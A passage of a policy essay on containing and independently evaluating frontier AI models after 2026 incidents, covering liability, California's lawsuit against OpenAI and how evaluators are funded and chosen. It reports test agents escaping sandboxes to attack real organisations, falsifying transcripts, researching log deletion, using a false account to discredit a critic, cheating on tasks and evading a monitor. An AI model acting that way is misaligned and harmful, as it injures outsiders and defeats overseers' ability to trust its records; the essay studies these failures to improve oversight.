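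The companies describe the fault differently. Anthropic and OpenAI told Semafor that Irregular had in effect left the connection open. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox and that there were no open issues. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but an injured organisation still can't tell from it which company had agreed to check the connection.

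Dividing the work can make containment worse. If a careful check finds an open connection 90% of the time, one company that always checks will miss it 10% of the time, and two companies that always check independently will both miss it only 1% of the time. But if each trusts the other and checks only half the time, both will miss it about 30% of the time (0.55²), three times as often as one company that always checks.

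Sharing a specialist host also exposes several developers to weaknesses in the same firm's procedures. Irregular ran the environments in cases involving three of the largest AI developers. A shared host can speed up repairs, too. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, and would not restore access until it had a new process for containing them.

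AISI's case fits neither pattern. It was both evaluator and host, and it knew the connection was open because it had chosen to test models under the conditions a real attacker would have. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. That delay is harder to excuse because AISI's agents began acting against real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped all its cyber evaluations. But AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

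Containment failed both where one body held all the roles and where several shared them, so separation alone did not prevent it. The cases can't show which arrangement is safer, because nobody has published how many tests ran without incident under each. Anthropic's rate of 6 runs in 141,006 isn't directly comparable with AISI's 10 in 122, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have got online, across many tests, while AISI counted runs from one evaluation in which internet access was already on. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two reports in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

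### Who could be liable to the people harmed

A model can't pay compensation or go to prison, so any legal liability has to fall on the companies and people who ran it. Three areas of law matter most, and each covers a different question about that liability.

A contract normally binds only those who make it. The organisations that Claude attacked were not party to any agreement between Anthropic and Irregular, so they probably couldn't sue under it, though it might determine which of the two companies reimburses the other. Hugging Face, however, may have a claim under its own terms of service, because OpenAI was a customer. GitHub confirmed that some actions by AISI's agent, which created false accounts on the platform, broke its terms. A court might then have to decide whether terms accepted by an agent bind the body running it.

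Negligence law can protect people who had no part in the test. The injured party generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The host could be at fault for leaving a connection open, the evaluator for giving careless instructions, and the provider for switching off safeguards without checking where the model would run. If more than one of them is at fault, many legal systems let the victim recover the whole loss from any one, who must then pursue the others for their share.

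Foreseeable harm is easier to blame on a defendant, and these harms became more foreseeable as the year went on. In April, a company whose test environment was accidentally connected to the internet could argue that nobody expected a model to attack real businesses through it. That argument became much weaker for everyone after 21 July. OpenAI would have had difficulty making it even before that date, because its staff had seen agents on the internet in May.

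Victims may still recover little. In negligence cases, courts in the United States and Britain often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which could include the cost of investigating a break-in. Someone an AI agent tried and failed to deceive may have no loss to claim. A government evaluator may also be immune from some claims, and a few laws protect private assessors.

Liability under computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, depends largely on what a person intended or knew. An engineer who believes a test is sealed off intends the model to attack only a simulation. That changes if the engineer learns that the model has broken into a real company's systems and lets it continue. The provider's permission is no defence, because the provider can't authorise an attack on somebody else's computers.

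Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters in a criminal case, but a company can be negligent without meaning any harm.

Victims who win a case also recover little if the defendant can't pay. If a test causes $50 million of damage and the only party at fault is a small host with $5 million of insurance, the victims could go uncompensated for most of their losses. A wealthy provider would avoid paying by hiring a careless host, unless the provider had been careless too. Requiring hosts to carry enough insurance before they receive a dangerous model would reduce this problem, because insurers would have a reason to inspect the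 containment.

### California's allegations against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Reuters describes as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowing agents to enter other people's systems. The state also alleges a public nuisance, which in California is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

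The state mainly argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI itself reported these incidents to the state, and IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

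OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. No court has ruled on the allegations.

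The comparison with other companies may help OpenAI show that its practices were normal for the industry. It doesn't rebut the allegation about foresight, because Anthropic said it didn't know about its open connection, whereas OpenAI had received warnings about its agents. A court may have to decide how much OpenAI should have understood from those warnings at the time.

Suing for public nuisance lets the state argue from the danger to the public, not only from the losses of particular victims, but winning might not compensate those victims. California wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one.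 The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, which could cost the company far more.

Other states have asked for more immediate action. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. They also called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. On that view, a provider has to show that a test is safe before running it.

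Lawsuits based on a company's own disclosures could discourage companies from looking for incidents. The figure of 80 exists because OpenAI looked for incidents and reported them. A company that never reviewed its logs would have fewer incidents on record and might face fewer claims. Requiring companies to search their logs after every dangerous test would remove this advantage.

### What to put in writing before a test

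The parties can prevent some of these failures by assigning each duty to a named body before the provider gives access to the model. The allocation below is based on what each party controls and on what went wrong in 2026.

| Duty | Who should hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limits of the test, tell the model the truth about them, and check that the tasks are solvable | Evaluator | Claude received false information about its internet access; OpenAI and AISI both had agents facing tasks that were, or seemed, impossible |
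| Seal the environment and justify any internet access | Host | The host controls the network |
| Check the seal before the first run | Provider, or an outside auditor if the provider is also the host | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection |
| Watch for harm to outsiders as the test runs | Host, with alerts copied to the other parties | OpenAI and AISI caught their agents through general security monitoring |
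| Stop the test | Any party acting alone; all must agree before it restarts | OpenAI let a test continue after an alert |
| Keep logs where the model can't alter them | Host, with a copy for the auditor | OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts |
| Warn anyone affected | Host, or the provider if the host misses the deadline | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |

Giving agents clear instructions and solvable tasks takes little effort and seems to help. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. AISI cautions that this isn't the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. In AISI's later tests, clearer instructions reduced Astra's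 attacks but didn't end them, so the test environment has to stay sealed even if the model ignores its instructions.

Deciding whether to allow internet access is harder. A real attacker would have it, so a sealed test can understate the danger. AISI now requires staff to justify access, and it is building finer controls over what its test networks can reach. Irregular cuts off access completely, which is safer for outsiders but makes its tests less realistic. The evaluator can say what a realistic test needs, but it shouldn't decide alone, because other people bear the risk.

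In June, OpenAI's responders presumed that the test should continue unless they had a reason to stop it. OpenAI's new rules reverse that presumption for the most serious alerts, which now summon staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

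This rule will interrupt many harmless tests. If a monitor wrongly raised a serious alert in one run in 1,000, a test with 20,000 runs would produce about 20 false alarms. Staff under pressure to finish might start dismissing alerts. That is a good reason to show the alerts to a party with no launch date to meet, and to require its agreement before a test restarts.

The logs need protection from the model as well as from the companies, because an investigator may never find out what a model did if it can alter the only copy. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained passages that agents had falsified. The falsification they saw was small in scale, but the agents were also researching how to edit and delete their records.

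The deadline for warning victims should run from the first credible evidence, including at weekends, because stolen credentials can remain usable during any delay. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations on the Monday, and it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report that Thursday. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had detected the intrusion, so they couldn't have begun protecting themselves without the warning.

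Outsiders also need a way to reach the host. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not which model was behind it, even though its investigation had turned up an OpenAI hostname, as it later told OpenAI. In AISI's case, according to SC Media, an outsider warned the project's maintainer about the malicious code, and the agent used a false account to discredit him. A host could register a contact, staffed day and night, for the network addresses it uses in dangerous tests. A victim who traced an attack to one of those addresses could then ask the host to stop it. The host wouldn't have to tell the model about the contact, so the test would stay just as realistic.

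## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A contract can give each party clear duties, but the provider usually chooses who signs it. CNA reports that experts worry the evaluators who review Anthropic and OpenAI may not be independent, because the companies choose them. Some of these evaluators take no money from the companies, so changing who pays wouldn't remove the concern.

Funding an evaluation, selecting the evaluator and accepting the report are separate decisions, and different parties can make them. Accepting the report means deciding that the work is good enough to pay for and use. When someone buys a house with a loan, the buyer often pays for the valuation, but the lender picks the valuer and decides whether to rely on the result. In the company-pays model, the assessed company makes all three decisions.

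The case for making AI companies pay for evaluation is strong, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, argues that AI companies should pay because they create the risks and profit from the products. It cites a 1983 analysis by Steven Shavell, in which those who carry out a risky activity know more about its dangers than others but may spend too little on studying or reducing them.

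### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can either report it plainly or play it down. Let p be the chance that the company rehires the evaluator after a lenient report, q the chance after an adverse one, and V the value of the future business. Leniency then raises the evaluator's expected income by (p − q)V. Let d be the chance that someone later exposes the leniency, and L the evaluator's loss if that happens. Leniency pays when

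(p − q)V > dL

The following figures are invented for illustration. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and V = $6 million, a lenient report is worth an extra $2.4 million to the evaluator. If exposure would cost the evaluator $10 million, it gains from leniency unless the chance of exposure is at least 24%. A small firm is harder to deter because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $5 million, the chance of exposure has to be at least 48% to deter it.

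If someone other than the company assigns the evaluators and ignores how their earlier reports turned out, p equals q and the gain from leniency disappears. But the company could still offer an assigned evaluator a private payment or a well-paid job later. With a 1% chance of exposure and a $10 million loss if exposed, any offer above $100,000 would exceed the expected loss. Assignment therefore works only if somebody also checks the evaluator's work.

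Leniency is usually less deliberate than the formula suggests. An evaluator can stop testing after one set-up reveals nothing, or describe a finding in milder words, without deciding to mislead anyone. Such choices are also harder to expose than a false number, which lowers d. But a company that wants to know its model's faults might prefer a strict evaluator, and then q would be higher than p. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company wants to know.

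### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that couldn't get a top grade of AAA from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on AAA grades for securities that were built on risky mortgages and lost their value when the housing market collapsed. In the formula, q was low and V was large. But an agency can also misjudge the housing market honestly, so the crash alone doesn't show how much of the agencies' error came from banks choosing and paying them.

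Two studies of credit ratings come closer to answering that. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) review both in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake, as the formula predicts when V rises.

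In 2008, New York's attorney general agreed with the credit rating agencies that banks would pay for ratings in advance. A bank could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still choose a different agency next time.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran the best test of what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court had introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the regulator.

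The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Most of the plants were textile plants, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

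The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a full audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
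4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges took the same measurement, 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

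In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at those with the highest readings.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Higher pay was probably not enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the trial raised the average fee by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit and expected no checks would have kept the extra money and still skipped the work. Some non-randomised evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus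 helped in the second year.

Two differences make the result harder to apply to AI. First, a second inspector can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument and get a figure that everyone accepts, whereas a second AI evaluator needs renewed access to the same version of the model and may share the first one's blind spots. If pay depended on agreement between them, an evaluator who found something the other had missed would lose money. Second, the Gujarat regulator acted on bad readings, and about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off in the year before the trial. Truthful reports might have changed much less if nobody had been willing to act on them.

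### How AI companies and evaluators handle the money now

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting company Accenture is the clearest current case of a provider paying its evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, so the figure isn't simply a fee. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it is urgent, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers'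 models and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

Anthropic and Accenture also do other business together. In December 2025, they formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform that the two launched together.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from evaluators, came out in September 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation agreement. It states that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, or have "other significant commercial business with them". It also asks for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the joint business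 group fits poorly with the letter's condition on commercial ties.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has since set out a different test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could pass this test and still fail the letter's. The letter's test is the better guide to incentives, because V includes all the business an evaluator could lose, not only the business it needs to survive. If Accenture expected $200 million of future work of all kinds from Anthropic, the invented rehiring chances used earlier would make a lenient report worth $80 million to Accenture. However, Accenture sells its judgement to thousands of clients, so it would also lose far more than a small firm if its leniency were exposed.

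Some of the letter's signatories run organisations, such as Transluce, that could compete with Accenture for this work and would benefit from the condition on commercial ties. The condition is still sound, but it would be more persuasive if these signatories accepted equally strict scrutiny of their own funding.

METR depends on donors. The Straits Times reports that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and that it was discussing taking part in Anthropic's programme with its own money. METR was not paid for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text.

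This removes the fee from V but not the access. METR can do this work only if a company invites it. When METR and Redwood wrote up the Hugging Face incident, the prospect of future invitations, not money, influenced some of their wording. An evaluator with its own funds can therefore still have a reason to be lenient if the company selects it.

### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking selection away from the company while leaving it with the bill. Their evaluators would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a designation and oversight body would license for particular kinds of work. The money would pass through the fund as follows:

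1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees in advance. The fee depends on the size of the company and on the expected work, including how many model families it has and how complex they are to assess. It doesn't depend on the result.
2. A fund administrator collects the fees. It operates under the designation body but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs take part. A public body approves its budget, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.
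3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts: evaluations; a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents; shared methods and new entrants; public reporting; and administration.
4. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first rejects unqualified bids and compares costs only among the rest. The company can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it can't choose a replacement.
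5. The IVO carries out its plan and records the reasons for any change. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO has collected its data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final report.
6. The company and the designation body receive the full report. If they dispute a finding, a panel of other IVOs reviews it, and the protected reserve pays for the review.

The administrator never sees the findings. It accepts the work if certified evaluators did it and followed the approved plan, so it can't reward a favourable conclusion or pay more for a longer list of faults. The plan would also give outsiders a list of intended tests, written before anyone knows the results, which is part of the record they lack when a company tests itself.

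However, an evaluator can follow a weak plan perfectly. The designation body would examine a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random, and good work would improve an IVO's chances of future assignments. But the reserve would pay for a repeat test only when documented risks or evidence justified one. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated readings at random, so even an auditor whose figures looked ordinary could expect to be checked. Setting aside part of the reserve for random repeats would bring the fund closer to the only version of this system tested in a randomised trial.

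An earlier proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), suggested that leading companies voluntarily contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each, to a fund. The fund would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, four to twenty times as much, though it covers more than individual assessments. Voluntary contributions would be quicker to arrange than a law, but a company could stop paying after a report it disliked.

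### What the precedents support

Kalkar and colleagues base their design partly on schemes in finance and medicine. These schemes show that a law can make companies pay for scrutiny, but they differ in who selects the assessor.

| Arrangement | Who funds it | Who selects the assessor | Who accepts the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-pays model | Assessed company | Assessed company | Assessed company |
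| US company audits | Company pays its auditor; compulsory fees pay for oversight of auditors | Company, from registered firms | Company, with later inspection by the oversight board |
| US drug review | Drug companies, through fees | Nobody needs to: the regulator does the review | Regulator |
| UK "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | Reviewed firm | Regulator or firm | Regulator |
| Gujarat trial | Central pool raised for the study | Researchers, at random | Regulator, with repeat measurements by colleges |
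| Proposed pooled fund | AI companies, through compulsory fees | Independent committee | Fund administrator, with quality reviews by the designation body |

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) collects compulsory fees from companies and can take legal action if they don't pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, oversees its budget. This system is a good precedent for collecting money to pay AI evaluators, but the fees fund the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. In 2013, more than a decade after Congress created the PCAOB, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

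Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The agency judges the evidence and decides whether to approve each drug, but the companies run most of the clinical trials that produce that evidence. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a government body with no product to sell would check the provider's test results and make the decision, but the provider would still design and run the tests.

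The British reviews are closest to what the pooled fund is meant to do. The Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent expert to review a firm at the firm's expense, and can appoint the expert itself. A regulator could order such a review of an AI company after an incident without first setting up a fund. But the authority may also let the firm appoint the expert, and the old incentive can then return. Even so, the firm has less room to look for a lenient reviewer when the regulator has ordered the review and will read the report.

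### Too few evaluators, too little time

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could measure the same pollutants in the same way, so it made little difference which one a plant was assigned. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI, and Kalkar and colleagues report that this group overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors, and that the two often share social circles and views about the risks. If only three organisations can test a model for a certain danger and two have conflicts of interest, the committee has only one left to choose.

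When evaluators are scarce and the law requires an evaluation, a company with no alternative has to rehire even a strict evaluator. This raises q, so the evaluator loses less by being honest. But L also falls, because the designation body can't easily suspend the only organisation able to do the work. Where evaluation is voluntary, the shortage gives the evaluator little protection, because the company can always drop the evaluation.

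Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to train newcomers and would let several IVOs work together under one lead organisation. This should help eventually, but new evaluators need practice on real systems, which only the companies can provide. For the first few years, the committee would probably assign most of the difficult work to the organisations the companies already invite.

Selecting an evaluator also takes time. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to the same paper. If bids, security checks and an objection from the company took six weeks, the evaluator would have less than three weeks before the next release. The committee could avoid this delay by assigning evaluators before it knew which models they would test. The Gujarat researchers similarly allocated auditors at the start of each year. An AI evaluator could serve one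 company for a year or two, with its staff already vetted, and then move on. It might grow sympathetic to the company, but it couldn't get its term extended by being lenient.

### Dependence on fees, and on donors

A fund can depend on its contributors even if none of them has a vote. If one company supplied 40% of the money and withheld it during a court case, the administrator might have to postpone evaluations of its competitors. Advance payment and a large reserve would reduce this pressure. Companies can also lobby the legislature that sets the fees. A government could use the designation body to favour evaluators who share its politics. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the body may need protection from political shifts.

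The administrator and the IVOs would also benefit from more evaluation, useful or not, because their income would grow with it. This is a good reason to have a separate public body approve the budget. Kalkar and her co-authors have some stake in this too, since two of them belong to Humane Intelligence, which works in AI evaluation.

Donor funding frees evaluators from depending on fees, but donors may have views of their own. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Opponents can then say that the campaigners are creating work for their sister organisations. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have already questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are a reason to check METR's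 findings, but they aren't evidence that any finding is wrong.

A donor's influence needn't favour the company. Leicht argues that evaluators gain media attention from dramatic findings about what a model can do. If donors were also more likely to renew a grant after an alarming report, q would exceed p and the evaluator would gain by exaggerating. Companies wouldn't always object, because a frightening result can also advertise a model's power. The two pressures could therefore lead an evaluator to overstate a model's abilities while understating any flaws in the company's safeguards.

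Leicht suggests leaving technical tests to commercial firms that are less attached to a cause, and letting government institutes or civil-society groups hire them. This, too, would take the choice of evaluator away from the assessed company. Political commitments are harder to detect than shareholdings, so disclosure rules won't catch all of them. A practical partial remedy, from the AI Evaluator Forum letter, is for companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. For the most important questions, the evaluators should also have different kinds of funding, so that one donor's preferences or one company's fees can't affect every report.

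### What a company could do without a law

No pooled fund of this kind exists for AI, and neither do many of the bodies needed to run one. A company that wants to give up control sooner could copy part of the setup of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board over six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the consent of a separate group of trustees.

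An AI company could pay several years of evaluation costs into a trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators. A harsh report in the first year then wouldn't put the second year's funding at risk. But Kalkar and colleagues note that Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded through a similar trust, still relies on Meta to top it up. An evaluator in its last funded year would also worry that a harsh report could end its funding. Paying each year's contribution three years ahead would postpone that problem for as long as the company kept paying, and would give the evaluator three years' notice if it stopped. The company would also have to guarantee access for the same period, because even a fully funded evaluator can do little without it.

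## Can the body that evaluates also audit, advise or regulate?

Outside funding and guaranteed access can make an evaluator independent of the company it assesses, but not impartial about its own earlier work. Suppose an organisation designs the tests for a model, tells the company how to fix the faults they reveal, and a year later audits the company's safety practices. If its tests missed something, it has to find and report its own mistake. Accountants call this a self-review threat. Their international code of ethics lists it separately from self-interest because it exists even when nobody pays the auditor.

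People who built a test have already judged it adequate, and if an assumption of theirs left a gap in it, the same assumption will probably keep them from noticing the gap. People who recommended a fix can't report that it failed without admitting they gave bad advice. People who wrote a rule may check carefully whether a company followed it but never ask whether it covers the real danger.

The best-known legal response is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Act bars auditors of public companies from selling them certain services, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and running the internal audit, all of which produce work the auditor would later have to check. It still allows most tax advice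 if the company's audit committee approves it in advance.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* applies the same reasoning to AI. Kalkar and her co-authors would forbid evaluators from selling advice or fixes to the companies they evaluate. The evaluator would describe the problem and the evidence needed to show the company had fixed it. The company would choose the fix, and the evaluator would then retest the system and look for new faults the fix had caused.

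This line is easy to draw for some findings and hard for others. When METR reported that changing one setting let an agent avoid Anthropic's monitor, the finding made the repair nearly obvious, but anyone could test whether the repair worked. If an evaluator recommends how many staff should review alerts, no simple test can show whether the number is right, and a later audit would depend largely on the evaluator's opinion of its own advice.

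### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie confidence in an auditor's conclusion to the access, time and independence the auditor had.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the conclusion can support | Independence safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; written-out reasoning; some internal information; key staff | No glaring faults in one system, if the company's statements are true | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
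| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Direct evidence about the areas examined; can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, several sources of income, published terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Very likely to be true; most concealment would come to light | Payment from a source other than the company; an oversight body that sees unredacted reports and can inspect the audit |
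| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, training data, weights and hardware, with short-notice inspections | Holds even against a company with large resources that is trying to cheat | Several independently selected teams; probably government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

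A higher level means that we can be more confident in the audit's conclusion, not that the company is safer. An AAL-3 audit could establish that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a company that advertised its level without the auditor's opinion would tell customers almost nothing about its safety.

Duration alone can also mislead about an assessment's AAL. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, which fits AAL-1. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would fit AAL-2 by length, but OpenAI selects the employees Apollo interviews, and the work covers only four agreed claims.

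At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and attacks the system in ways the company hasn't tried. This is self-review if the auditor supplied the tests the company relies on, but not if the company designed them. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes results from Irregular's hacking tests, so Irregular could not independently audit that part of the card.

The proposed safeguards would also bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company and require audit firms to separate assurance from consulting. No single client could provide a material share of a firm's revenue, which other fields often define as 10% or 15%. People moving between an auditor and a company would first have to wait.

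Because so few people are qualified, a former employee of the company might still contribute as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. The lead auditor would remain responsible for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, partly to discourage them from acting as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest.

Their paper illustrates how few people do this work. It classes METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as one of the first AAL-1 audits, and three of the paper's contributors work for METR. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim, and the classification may well be correct, but it would be more persuasive from a group without METR staff.

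### Four principles for dividing authority

Kalkar and colleagues divide authority among institutions instead of grading the audit:

1. Findings are evidence, not verdicts. Evaluators report what they found, and regulators, courts, insurers or buyers decide what to do about it.
2. Those who set the rules do not apply them. Lawmakers decide which systems need evaluation, and standards bodies decide what to evaluate them against. Neither runs the evaluations.
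3. Those who apply the rules do not police themselves. A designation and oversight body licenses evaluators and reviews their work without doing evaluations. Other bodies certify individual evaluators and settle disputes.
4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them. This is the purpose of the pooled fund.

The first principle limits the evaluator's power and also reduces self-review. When new evidence arrived, an evaluator who had only reported a success rate could revise it more easily than one who had approved the release and so had a reason to defend that decision.

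At present, the second principle is probably the hardest to follow, because the people who know enough to write good rules also run the tests or build the models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways for outsiders to design tests of models like OpenAI's. The company has useful experience. For example, it explains that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas current models also act as agents. But a company that helps set the standards for testing its own models could favour methods it expects them to pass. METR has likewise published views on what companies should disclose about risk and suggested priorities for the US government's AI Action Plan.

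Both can advise a standards body without deciding what it adopts. But until the missing oversight, certification and validation bodies are set up, existing organisations will combine roles that would be separate under the principles.

### METR as evaluator, reviewer and investigator

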